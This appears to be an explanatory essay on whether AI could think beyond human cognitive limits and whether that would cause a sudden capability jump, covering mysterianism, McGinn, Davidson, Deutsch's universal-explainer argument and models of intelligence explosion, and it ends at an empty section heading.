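# Could AI think beyond human cognitive limits, and would that cause a sudden jump in capability?

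## What would it mean for a machine to think beyond human limits?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of limits human thought has. Some limits come from slow nerves and short lives. Others, if they exist, come from the way human minds form ideas, and would prevent people from understanding certain truths however long they worked. A machine built differently from a brain might have neither kind of limit. Some people also expect that a machine that got past human limits would become far more capable almost at once.

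David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that his dog, which can sit on command and fetch a ball, cannot imagine that its metal food can was once rock. More time with the can would presumably not help, and the dog may have no way of noticing that it lacks the idea. Wolpert wonders whether some truths are beyond people in the same way. The comparison proves little by itself, because people, unlike dogs, can write down their guesses and pass unsolved problems to later generations.

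### Four kinds of limit

A *resource limit* is a limit of memory, speed, attention or lifespan that more time or better tools would ease. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives the example of human working memory, which holds no more than about seven listed items at once. Human behaviour is also slow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second while behaviour puts out about ten. Other researchers contest the second number, which depends on what one counts. For typing, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, only the choice of key counts, because hitting the same key harder doesn't change the text. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, which is higher but still tiny beside the input.

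Resource limits can put a truth out of practical reach even when every idea in it is ordinary. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) points out that some theorems have very long proofs compared with their statements. A mathematician who works slowly and makes mistakes may never finish such a proof. Paper, colleagues and computers help, and philosophers call such aids cognitive scaffolding.

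A *conceptual limit* would be a limit on which concepts a mind can form at all, however much time and help it had. The usual illustration is the dog and its can. There is no agreed example for people, partly because anyone who could fully explain the missing concept would already have it. The philosopher Colin McGinn named the general thesis cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, warn against confusing closure with a failure of imagination. Probably nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but mathematicians have the concept and can count its 24 faces and 32 edges and describe its symmetries.

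A *knowledge limit* is the boundary of what people have so far discovered and written down. General relativity lay beyond it in 1900, although many physicists alive then later learned the theory. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) distinguishes new ideas from unthinkable ones, which are easy to confuse. An AI system might produce an idea that no research community was likely to reach but that people understand once they see it. It might also rely internally on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, which is a much stronger claim.

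*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) expresses a similar difference with sets. C<sub>M</sub> is the set of concepts a machine uses, and C<sub>H</sub> is the set of concepts people understand. The remainder, C<sub>M</sub> \ C<sub>H</sub>, contains the concepts the machine uses but people do not understand. Alien concepts, C<sub>A</sub>, are those in the remainder that people could never understand, even with good explanations and memory aids. Finding a concept in the remainder is fairly easy in principle, but showing that it belongs to C<sub>A</sub> is much harder, because people can fail for years to understand a concept that is merely difficult.

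Not everyone accepts that conceptual limits are different in kind from resource limits. The forum post *why do people think humans are stupid* argues that ideas no human can fully grasp are simply too large for working memory, and that a pen or a smartphone gets around the problem. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, observes that human languages all tend to have perhaps 30,000 common words, and suggests that this number may reflect brain size. If so, a bigger brain might hold more concepts, and resource limits and conceptual limits would be hard to separate.

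Finally, a *limit on all reasoners* is one that provably holds for machines as well as people. The best known concerns the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no such tester can exist.

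### Which limits a machine could escape

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which are neural networks (large webs of adjustable numbers). They learn from a vast body of mostly human writing to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions or write software. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts and is adjusted to favor whatever earned a reward. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all this training.

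In mathematics, the reward can come from a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean's small core only checks proofs, so a bug in the tools that help write them cannot make a false proof pass. A proof checker is one kind of verifier, a procedure that determines whether a learning system's answer is right without a human judge. The rules of a game can serve the same purpose.

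Machines are already free of many of the resource limits on human thought. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes much of the character of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which Griffiths estimates would take someone more than 5,000 years of nonstop talking to say. Engineers can also copy a trained network directly, whereas people cannot copy what they have learned into another brain.

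The hardware differs just as widely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. This ratio of roughly ten million does not measure relative thinking speed, because a nerve impulse and a chip cycle do different amounts of work.

A machine's behaviour can look strange to people just because it has escaped a human resource limit, so strangeness alone is weak evidence that it uses concepts people cannot think. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, for which computers have found a solution of 20 moves or fewer from every starting position. These solutions follow no simple pattern and are stored in an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. Their method relies on intermediate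 goals, such as finishing one side, because people cannot compute all the way to the end. Griffiths gives the same explanation for why Go experts have found some computer play alien. The computer may choose a move for a small expected advantage many turns later, with no nearer purpose that a person could name.

If conceptual limits exist, a machine with a different structure might avoid the human ones, but it would probably have its own. In a passage that Boudry and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite thinking system has some built-in structure, so there are thoughts it cannot think. A language model could also inherit human limits from the human text it is trained on.

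The knowledge limit is less of a barrier, since people move past it whenever they discover something. A system trained on human writing starts from what people already know and needs a way to go further, such as search with a verifier.

Some limits apply to all reasoners, including machines. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) discusses the halting problem and Claude Shannon's laws on storing and concealing information, and argues that a very intelligent AI would be more likely to undermine the assumptions behind such a limit than to break the limit itself. In the halting problem, no test can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a test that fails on some programs might still work on nearly all the programs anyone cares about.

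### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but need not be faster at the tasks they can do. The guide compares this advantage over people to the advantage people have over other animals.

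Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only quality superintelligence requires a qualitatively different mind. A million fast copies of one good mathematician would all still think like that mathematician. But Bostrom held that each form could eventually lead to the others. For example, a team of very fast, humanlike researchers might design a mind quite unlike their own.

### Jumps, steady growth and explosions

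*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, defines a discontinuity as "a very large and very sudden jump in AI capabilities" relative to the earlier trend. A *capability jump* is the same thing, and is naturally measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the best score on a test has been rising by ten points a year and a new system adds forty points in a month, that is a jump of about four years. If scores had already been rising by forty points a month, the same gain would be fast growth but not a jump.

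An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which, by the project's definition, AI at about the human level speeds up the improvement of AI hardware or software so much that progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range. In the classic version, which Bostrom describes in the online magazine Edge, a machine designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one still, with each cycle quicker than the last. The loop can also run through many systems and research groups. It does not have to explode, and Carlsmith points out that feedback loops can peter out. In the project's model, a software explosion requires that improvements do not become steeply harder to find, that no ceiling lies just above human ability, and that progress is limited more by intelligence than by physical processes that nobody can speed up.

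A jump and an explosion can each happen without the other. Yearly gains of 10, 15, 30 and then 80 points might come from a feedback loop, but the last gain would not be a jump, because an observer who had noticed the acceleration would have expected it. A single new training method might add 40 points overnight without starting a feedback loop. The project's summary of well-known positions lists the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting both a jump and an explosion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects an explosion without a jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, though he still foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

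### The five-step argument

The argument that AI could exceed human cognitive limits and so jump suddenly in capability has five steps. If each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold, there is about a 33% chance that all five hold. Even if one fails, a jump could still happen in another way. For example, developers might have so much spare hardware when they first reach human-level AI that they could scale it up at once.

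1. Human thought has real limits. In its strong form this means conceptual limits, which no scaffolding could remove. A weaker form needs only resource limits that scaffolding eases too little or too slowly to matter.

2. A machine need not share them. The brain is one particular organ, with a fixed size and energy supply, and other designs are possible. The open question is whether systems that learn from human text and human judgments end up with human limits anyway.

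3. What lies beyond the limits matters for practical capability. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an earlier essay with the same title as the book, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. But greater intelligence does not pay off everywhere. Checkers is a solved game, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) notes, so no mind of any kind can improve on the best known play. Some truths that people cannot grasp might be equally useless.

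4. A machine reaches it abruptly, and not piece by piece. This could happen if one last component made all the others work. The *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* model calls this a case of "missing gears" and offers the digital copy of a brain as a likely example, since a copy that is 99% finished presumably has nothing like 99% of the abilities. If human limits give way one at a time, each step past them might look like ordinary progress.

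5. No other bottleneck absorbs the gain. A machine with ideas that no person could have would still need chips and electricity, and in many fields it would have to wait for experiments to finish.

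## Are there ideas that no human mind could grasp?

The strong form of the five-step argument's first step requires conceptual limits. Several philosophers have argued that such limits exist, mostly in discussing consciousness rather than machines. Owen Flanagan called these philosophers the "new mysterians", and the name stuck. They usually start from biology, arguing that the brain is an organ, that other organs do some things well and other things not at all, and that it would be odd if the human brain were the one exception.

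### Problems and mysteries

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude them. He argues that children pick up any human language with little teaching because they have an inborn language faculty suited to languages of a certain type. The same faculty makes languages of other types unlearnable. Chomsky supposes that people also have a "science forming faculty", and he expects it to have blind spots for the same reason. Boudry and colleagues quote him as calling the existence of such limits a "truism".

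The comparison with language is weaker evidence for limits on human thought than it seems. No known human language forms questions by reversing the order of all the words in a sentence, and a child probably could not pick up such a rule in the ordinary way. Although the rule lies outside the language faculty, people can easily understand it and apply it with pencil and paper, because they have other ways of thinking about it. A limit in one faculty would put an idea beyond human understanding only if no other faculty could make up for it.

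In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind has built-in structure and so must miss some thoughts, a condition he called epistemic boundedness. His argument does not depend on evolution. He dismissed the alternative, a mind open to every truth, as "just incoherent".

A fixed structure may limit a system very little. An adding machine can only add, but a general-purpose computer, whose structure is also fixed, can run any program if it has enough memory and time. The only computations it can't do are those that no computer can do. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine, while humans, with their tools, may be like the computer. This is close to the physicist David Deutsch's claim that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained.

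In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that nothing rules out truths that no human could grasp. He started from realism, the view that the world is as it is whether or not anyone can think about it. People blind from birth cannot form the concept of how red looks, and a person whose mind stopped developing at the age of nine could not follow general relativity. Nagel saw no reason why ordinary adults could not be in the same position with some other truths. He did not need an example of such a truth, because he was arguing only that they are possible.

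### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, goes further and names a truth he thinks people can never grasp, the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. He first describes a mind of the kind the philosopher David Hume thought people had, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never reach the explanation, which concerns unseen molecules, even though nothing about the gas itself would be mysterious. McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they try to understand their own brains, and his argument has five parts.

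1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains are conscious. Life arose from lifeless matter by natural means, and consciousness is a later biological development, so he rejects both miracles and facts that have no explanation.

2. Introspection cannot reveal P. A person who attends closely to a pain learns what the pain is like, and learns nothing about how neurons produce it.

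3. Perception cannot reveal P. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to make consciousness intelligible.

4. Inference from what people perceive cannot reach P either. People form the concept of a molecule by thinking of something like a visible object, only much smaller. To explain physical observations of the brain they need only more physical concepts, so P would never come up.

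5. Introspection and perception, together with the inferences they support, are the only routes to P. People therefore cannot form the concept of P.

This kind of closure has little to do with difficulty. McGinn suspects that P is rather simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. He also holds that greater intelligence alone would not help, since descendants with far larger frontal lobes still could not grasp P if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. By the same reasoning, making a machine that learned from camera images and human writing larger or faster would not help it solve this problem. It would need a different way of forming concepts. McGinn can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and consciousness the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses. He leaves open whether any possible mind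 could solve the problem.

The example of numbers weakens the fifth part of the argument. If people already form mathematical concepts that do not come from perception or introspection, McGinn needs to explain why they could not use the same ability to understand the brain, and he does not. The fourth part is also doubtful. Physicists did not arrive at quantum states by thinking of very small visible objects. And scientists who study consciousness compare brain scans with what people report experiencing, so experience is part of their data from the start.

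McGinn challenges readers to think of any perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness, which is hard to do. But people would also fail if the problem were merely hard and the science young. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, suggests that the missing concept might come from work on a quite different problem. Similarly, someone who had not heard of electromagnetism might be persuaded by arguments that light could never be physical.

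McGinn has a separate argument about the experiences of other animals, which *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets out step by step. To understand a theory, one must grasp every concept in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation contains the concept of that experience. A person can grasp that concept only by having such experiences. People cannot have them, so they cannot understand the theory. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that no theory should have to supply its readers with concepts of experiences they have never had. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* replies that McGinn does not require this, because a theory can explain the facts even if some readers cannot understand it.

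A bat's experience of echolocation is probably the best candidate for something no human mind could grasp. People can learn how a bat's ears and brain work and predict where it will fly. The only thing they cannot learn is what echolocation feels like to the bat. Greater intelligence would not give them that knowledge, and a machine with no such experiences would lack it too.

### Can people ask a question whose answer they could never understand?

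McGinn also argues by analogy with animals. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, and human minds are biological products too, so they may also be unable to grasp some things. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel both reply that the analogy fails because humans have language. A rat neither understands trigonometry nor is puzzled by it, whereas people can at least state the problem of consciousness.

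According to Bevandić's summary, Kriegel holds that anyone who understands a question must know what would count as an answer. A person who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know what John weighs, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. On this view, a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Someone who could not understand any possible solution to a problem would therefore not fully understand the problem, and would have no basis for calling it unsolvable.

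*On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes Dennett's version, which starts from an imaginary library containing every possible book. One of these books must be the best account of consciousness written in fewer than 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why, if people can understand every such sentence, they could not understand the book.

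The library must contain a best book on consciousness, but that book might be poor. If the solution needed a concept that English lacked and that no series of English definitions could introduce, even the best English book would leave the solution out. Dennett assumes that the solution can be put into English, which McGinn would deny.

Demircioğlu defends the analogy by distinguishing closure that depends on language from closure that does not. Colour-blind animals are closed to redness, but not because they cannot understand questions about it. If closure can have causes unrelated to language, having a language does not protect people from it. Demircioğlu claims only that the analogy makes human closure a serious possibility. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued similarly that there might be life on other planets, because they resemble the Earth in having moons and receiving light from the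 sun.

In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioğlu also rejects Kriegel's more direct argument. Bevandić gives some of the counterexamples. A child can ask where something is, even though some possible answers involve the theory of relativity. Someone who can count only to ten and has never heard of pounds can still ask what John weighs. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red. Each understands the question well enough to ask it, so understanding a question seems to require less than Kriegel supposes.

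People can ask about almost anything by referring to it indirectly. "Whatever it is about the brain that makes it conscious" refers to P, if P exists, without describing it. So being able to ask about consciousness does not show that people could understand the answer. But the example of colour-blindness has a weakness too. A colour-blind physicist can learn everything about the wavelengths of light, and instruments can detect ultraviolet, which nobody can see. Like the bat, these cases show that people and animals can be closed to experiences, but not that anyone is closed to a theory.

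### Wolpert's arguments from evolution and mathematics

Wolpert considers physical reality as a whole and largely sets consciousness aside. One of his arguments rests on how much energy thinking uses. Brain tissue uses more energy for its mass than any other organ except the heart and liver. Complicated abilities such as vision and immune defence are common among living things, but high abstract intelligence is extremely rare. Wolpert thinks the simplest explanation is that the disadvantages of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits. If so, one would expect people to have barely enough of it to live as hunter-gatherers. If a complete science requires some mental ability that neither helped people survive nor was a side effect of one that did, then people do not have it.

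The evolutionary facts give no reason to believe that a complete science requires such an ability. The expectation that people have only the bare minimum also fits badly with the fact that brains that evolved on the African savanna worked out quantum mechanics. Wolpert recognizes this problem and suggests that tools and culture built on each other to enlarge the abilities people already had, perhaps without adding new kinds of ability. Some philosophers argue the opposite, that brains that use so much energy would never have evolved unless they made the world intelligible. That argument is no stronger, because our ancestors had to understand animals and weather, not electrons. The energy that brain tissue needs is a good explanation for resource limits such as a small working memory, but weak evidence for conceptual limits.

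Wolpert also argues by induction from other species. No other species has ever been able to fully understand physical reality, because human science contains things that none of its members could learn. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if all n cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next case has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

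Laplace's rule works only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever affects the outcome, as when someone draws balls from the same urn. Humans do not resemble the other species in this way, because no other species in the sample has writing or science, which might let a species get past its original limits. If a billion species cannot write, the rule also gives humans about a one in a billion chance of being able to write. Wolpert himself calls his argument crude.

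He also argues that because the range of mental abilities across all living things has grown over evolutionary time, some future organisms will probably have kinds of ability that no living species has. This may be true, but a new ability doesn't necessarily bring truths that nobody else can represent. For example, engineers who can't echolocate have still understood the principle well enough to build sonar.

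Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite series of such statements. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert finds it suspicious that the deepest nature of reality should happen to fit the system people developed for talking to each other. He imagines an ant that can describe the universe only in pheromone trails and thinks itself lucky that they are enough. A richer mathematics might have proofs with infinitely many steps, or proofs that are not sequences at all.

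Finite strings can express a good deal about infinite things, though. Every computer program is a finite string, so all possible programs can be listed in order. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the real numbers, so nearly all real numbers have digits that no program can produce. A student can learn this proof in an afternoon, even though nobody could write out even one of these numbers in full. Wolpert's answer is that mathematicians do study infinitely long formulas, but they use finite sentences that only refer to such things from outside. How much this matters depends on whether a person can understand something by referring to it correctly.

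Digital computers also work with finite strings from a finite alphabet, including the text that a language model reads and writes. So even if Wolpert's argument succeeds and finite strings leave out part of reality, current AI has the same limit as people. He mentions the possibility of physical devices that could do more than any ordinary computer, but nobody has built one.

### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

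Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "understand". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes representational closure, which is being unable ever to produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, which is being unable ever to find that theory intuitive. Either can occur without the other. Astronomers once understood Ptolemy's Earth-centred system very well, but it was false. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of the quantum world, and many say it makes no intuitive sense.

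Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that a true theory of consciousness would always feel baffling, and that he confuses this with people never being able to find one. As evidence of the confusion, they quote a later book in which he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray".

The accusation is only partly fair to the 1989 argument. Its claim about perception does rest on what people would find satisfying, but its claim about inference concerns how people form concepts. If that second claim were true, the theory would be out of reach. McGinn says the mystery would go away if God gave people the concept of P. Vlerick and Boudry show that bafflement is poor evidence of closure, but they acknowledge that people might still be closed to something.

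Quantum mechanics shows that people can use a theory without being able to picture what it describes. Physicists assign each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and the probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. Suppose a photon can reach a detector by two routes, with an amplitude of 1/2 for one and −1/2 for the other. If one route is blocked, the photon arrives a quarter of the time. If both are open, the amplitudes add up to zero and it never arrives. Nobody can picture how opening a second route could stop a small ball from arriving, but the arithmetic is easy and experiments confirm the result.

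Even the lack of intuition is a matter of degree, according to Boudry and colleagues. Physicists borrow images from everyday life, such as waves and entangled ropes, and drop them when they mislead. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they find the error. Images also build on one another. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system. People had once found it hard to accept that planets circle the sun, and Isaac Newton made it easier by comparing an orbit to the path of a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

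Boudry and colleagues also object that mysterians consider only the unaided brain, although scientists work in groups and use instruments, notation and computers. No one could model the climate in their head. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the community as a whole does. To show how easy it is to underrate these aids, they imagine extraterrestrials who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, find brains adapted to slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. The visitors would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

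People can keep combining old tools with new ones, and nobody knows what they will invent. A mysterian would therefore have to show that no combination of tools could ever help with a given problem, which seems close to impossible. If human understanding does run out, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to slow gradually and take more and more effort, rather than stop suddenly. In that case the limit would be one of resources.

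This optimism also generalizes from a biased sample. The mysteries people remember solving are the ones they could solve, and they might not have noticed an idea they couldn't grasp. Scaffolding also raises a difficulty when the tool does most of the thinking. If a computer makes a correct prediction that nobody can explain, people have the prediction, but it is a stretch to say they grasp the idea behind it.

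### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that a creature with radically different concepts would have a language we could not translate. But our only evidence that a creature's noises are a language is that someone can interpret at least some of them, so if every attempt failed, we would have no reason to think the creature was saying anything.

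Davidson rejected the idea that a language could have true sentences we could not translate. He argued that we cannot understand what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translation. For example, an English speaker explains what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that snow is white, which translates the sentence.

Davidson thought that cases of partial failure were no clearer. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise the interpreter can't work out what their words mean. Once most of the sentences match, the interpreter can treat any remaining mismatch as a difference of opinion rather than a difference in concepts.

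Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* by imagining a world in which nobody's mind develops beyond that of a nine-year-old. One of these people suspects there are truths none of them could ever understand. By Davidson's standard the suspicion is meaningless, since nobody there could translate a physics textbook, but it would be correct. A truth can exist even if a particular group of people could not recognise a statement of it.

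Davidson's argument is also weaker against a mind that has most human concepts and a few that humans lack. People could translate most of what such a mind said, so they would know it was using a language, but they could not follow the rest. They could call the rest strange opinions, but that would become hard to believe if predictions based on it kept coming true. Davidson's point about evidence still applies to machines, because people would have little reason to credit a machine with hidden ideas if they could interpret nothing it did.

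### What is left of the thesis

The most defensible version of the thesis is only that nothing guarantees humans can grasp every truth, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they could. That doesn't establish which ideas humans can't grasp, how many there are, or whether any would be useful. People do seem unable to grasp some experiences, such as what it is like to be a bat. But nobody has given a convincing argument that a particular theory would stay out of reach whatever tools people developed. The five-step argument can therefore assume resource limits, but it can treat conceptual limits only as a possibility.

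McGinn's *Cognitive Closure Generalized* applies the word "closure" to poor memory, limited attention and sentences too long to follow. These limits are real, but they are resource limits, and stretching the word to include them can make closure look better supported than it is.

Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could grasp, because explaining it to other people would show that humans can grasp it. People can use a phrase like "the property that explains consciousness" without understanding the property or knowing whether it is beyond human understanding, undiscovered or nonexistent.

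Wolpert argues that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, does not even have the notion of a question, and he wonders whether people lack something equally basic. If they do, they might have no sign of it. He concludes that people can never rule out inconceivable truths, because something they cannot conceive of might always be affecting what they observe. He also concludes that in practice they cannot confirm such truths. The lack of examples is therefore not much evidence against the existence of ideas that no human could grasp, but the case for them has to be indirect.

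A different kind of mind might provide better evidence, just as people can tell that a dog lacks an idea because they have the idea themselves. Wolpert suggests that people might one day ask extraterrestrials, redesigned descendants of humans or AI systems whether there are ideas humans cannot grasp. An AI system's claim to have such an idea would not be enough, since people could not check the idea itself. But they could check whether the system kept making correct predictions that no human theory explained, and whether good teachers, using many kinds of explanation, kept failing to teach the idea.

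## If humans can follow any computation, can they understand anything a machine can?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a machine might think faster and remember more than people, but it could never understand something that people could not. Part of his argument comes from a 1930s discovery about what computers can do.

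### What a universal computer can do

Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living by following rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing analysed what such a worker can do. The worker can tell apart only a finite number of symbols and can see only a limited stretch of paper at once. The worker's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the worker's state of mind, and the number of possible states is finite. Turing described a simple imaginary device, the Turing machine, that can imitate this worker. It reads one square of a paper tape at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and what state it enters.

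Turing also proved that a single universal machine can simulate every other Turing machine by reading a description of the other machine from its tape and carrying out the steps. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite and it will eventually break.

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any method that a person could follow by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines such a method as a finite list of exact instructions that reaches its result in a finite number of steps and that a person can carry out with only paper and pencil and "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Turing thought nobody could prove the thesis, because "by rote" is an informal idea, though some logicians now disagree. The best evidence for it is that the logician Alonzo Church and others started from very different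 definitions and arrived at the same set of functions.

Conversely, a person can follow any Turing machine's program, because the program is a list of simple instructions. In this sense humans can follow any computation, given unlimited time, patience and paper.

The thesis is about what people can compute by rote, and leaves open whether some machine could compute more. Deutsch proposed a stronger principle in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Fox (2024) defends a similar principle in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. As far as anyone knows, everything in nature obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. Fox concludes that no intelligent machine could compute anything that a Turing machine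 cannot, though it could compute the same things using less time or other resources.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch has explained his reasoning in the book and in interviews, including Patel's *David Deutsch*. It has roughly these steps.

1. With enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that any computer can run.

2. Anything that thinks is a physical system, so it does nothing that a universal computer could not do.

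3. The hardware of two thinking things can therefore differ only in speed and memory, as far as their range of thought is concerned.

4. People can add speed and memory, with pencil and paper, with computers, and perhaps one day with devices joined to the brain.

5. Anything that some mind can explain and understand, people can understand too.

6. No machine could therefore understand something that people could not.

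Step 5 takes the argument from computing to understanding. The first four steps show at most that people and their tools can perform the same operations as a machine. Deutsch recognises that this isn't enough and gives a separate reason for step 5. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that a realm only superhumans could explain is no better than a realm of gods, since anyone could make up such a realm and nothing would count against it.

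This is a good reason not to use an inexplicable realm to explain anything in particular, but a weaker reason to think that everything can be explained to people. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't learn it, and a truth that people can't learn might also have a good explanation.

Deutsch also argued to Patel that people could use artificial brain parts to make up for any special hardware in an alien or an AI. He imagined someone born without the part of the brain needed for mathematical insight. In his view, that part can only be a computing device that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial part that sent the same signals would give the person the missing ability.

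But that would show what people could understand after someone rebuilt their brains. Deutsch also told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind if its neurons were intricately changed. If that counts as being able to understand something, then apes can understand quantum theory. The difference between humans and apes would then have to lie in the program that human brains run, not in universal hardware. Nobody knows enough about that program to say that it can learn everything.

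Being able to run a program also doesn't mean being able to find it. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch pointed out that a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge and that someone has to create the knowledge needed to program it. A human brain might be able to hold a theory that no human would ever think of, and if a machine found that theory first, people might still be able to learn it.

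### The cost of following a computation

The main reply to Deutsch is that universality doesn't account for how much work a computation takes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that philosophers have paid much attention to whether a computer can solve a problem and too little to how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. He thinks some differences in quantity are so large that people have to treat them as differences in quality, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

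Suppose a large language model uses 500 billion adjustable numbers to produce each token of text. With one multiplication and one addition for each number, it does about a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) arithmetic operations per token. A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to produce the first token and about 32 million years to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. The model's numbers, printed 1,000 to a page, would fill a million books of 500 pages each.

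Deutsch could accept all of this. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he told Patel that people could not solve some versions of it in the age of the universe. But he argues that people don't have to work by hand. If eight billion people could divide the trillion operations perfectly, they would compute a token in about two minutes, while a computer can do it in a fraction of a second.

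But a computer saves time by doing the steps itself, so the person using it no longer follows them. Humans could follow any computation only if they had unlimited time.

### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Even with unlimited time, following a computation would not be enough to understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He carries out every step without knowing what the conversation is about. Some critics reply that the man and the book together might understand Chinese, but the man himself still would not. Someone who spent 32,000 years working out a token by hand would not gain understanding that way either.

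A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says they could have learned in kindergarten to carry out the operations of Boolean logic, on which computer circuits depend, but would have had no idea what the operations were for. A child who forgot one of the rules could not have worked it out again. People who understand a procedure can usually recover a lost step, notice a mistake and say what would happen if something changed.

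A person can also understand a computation without carrying it out. Computing a trillion digits of π takes far more than a trillion operations, but a student can learn the short program that does it and the proof that the program works. How hard a computation is to understand therefore depends less on the number of steps than on whether they have an explanation short enough to learn. The program that runs a language model is fairly short too, but most of what the model can do depends on its billions of learned numbers. The theory of universal computers doesn't guarantee that those numbers have a short explanation.

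### The forum debate

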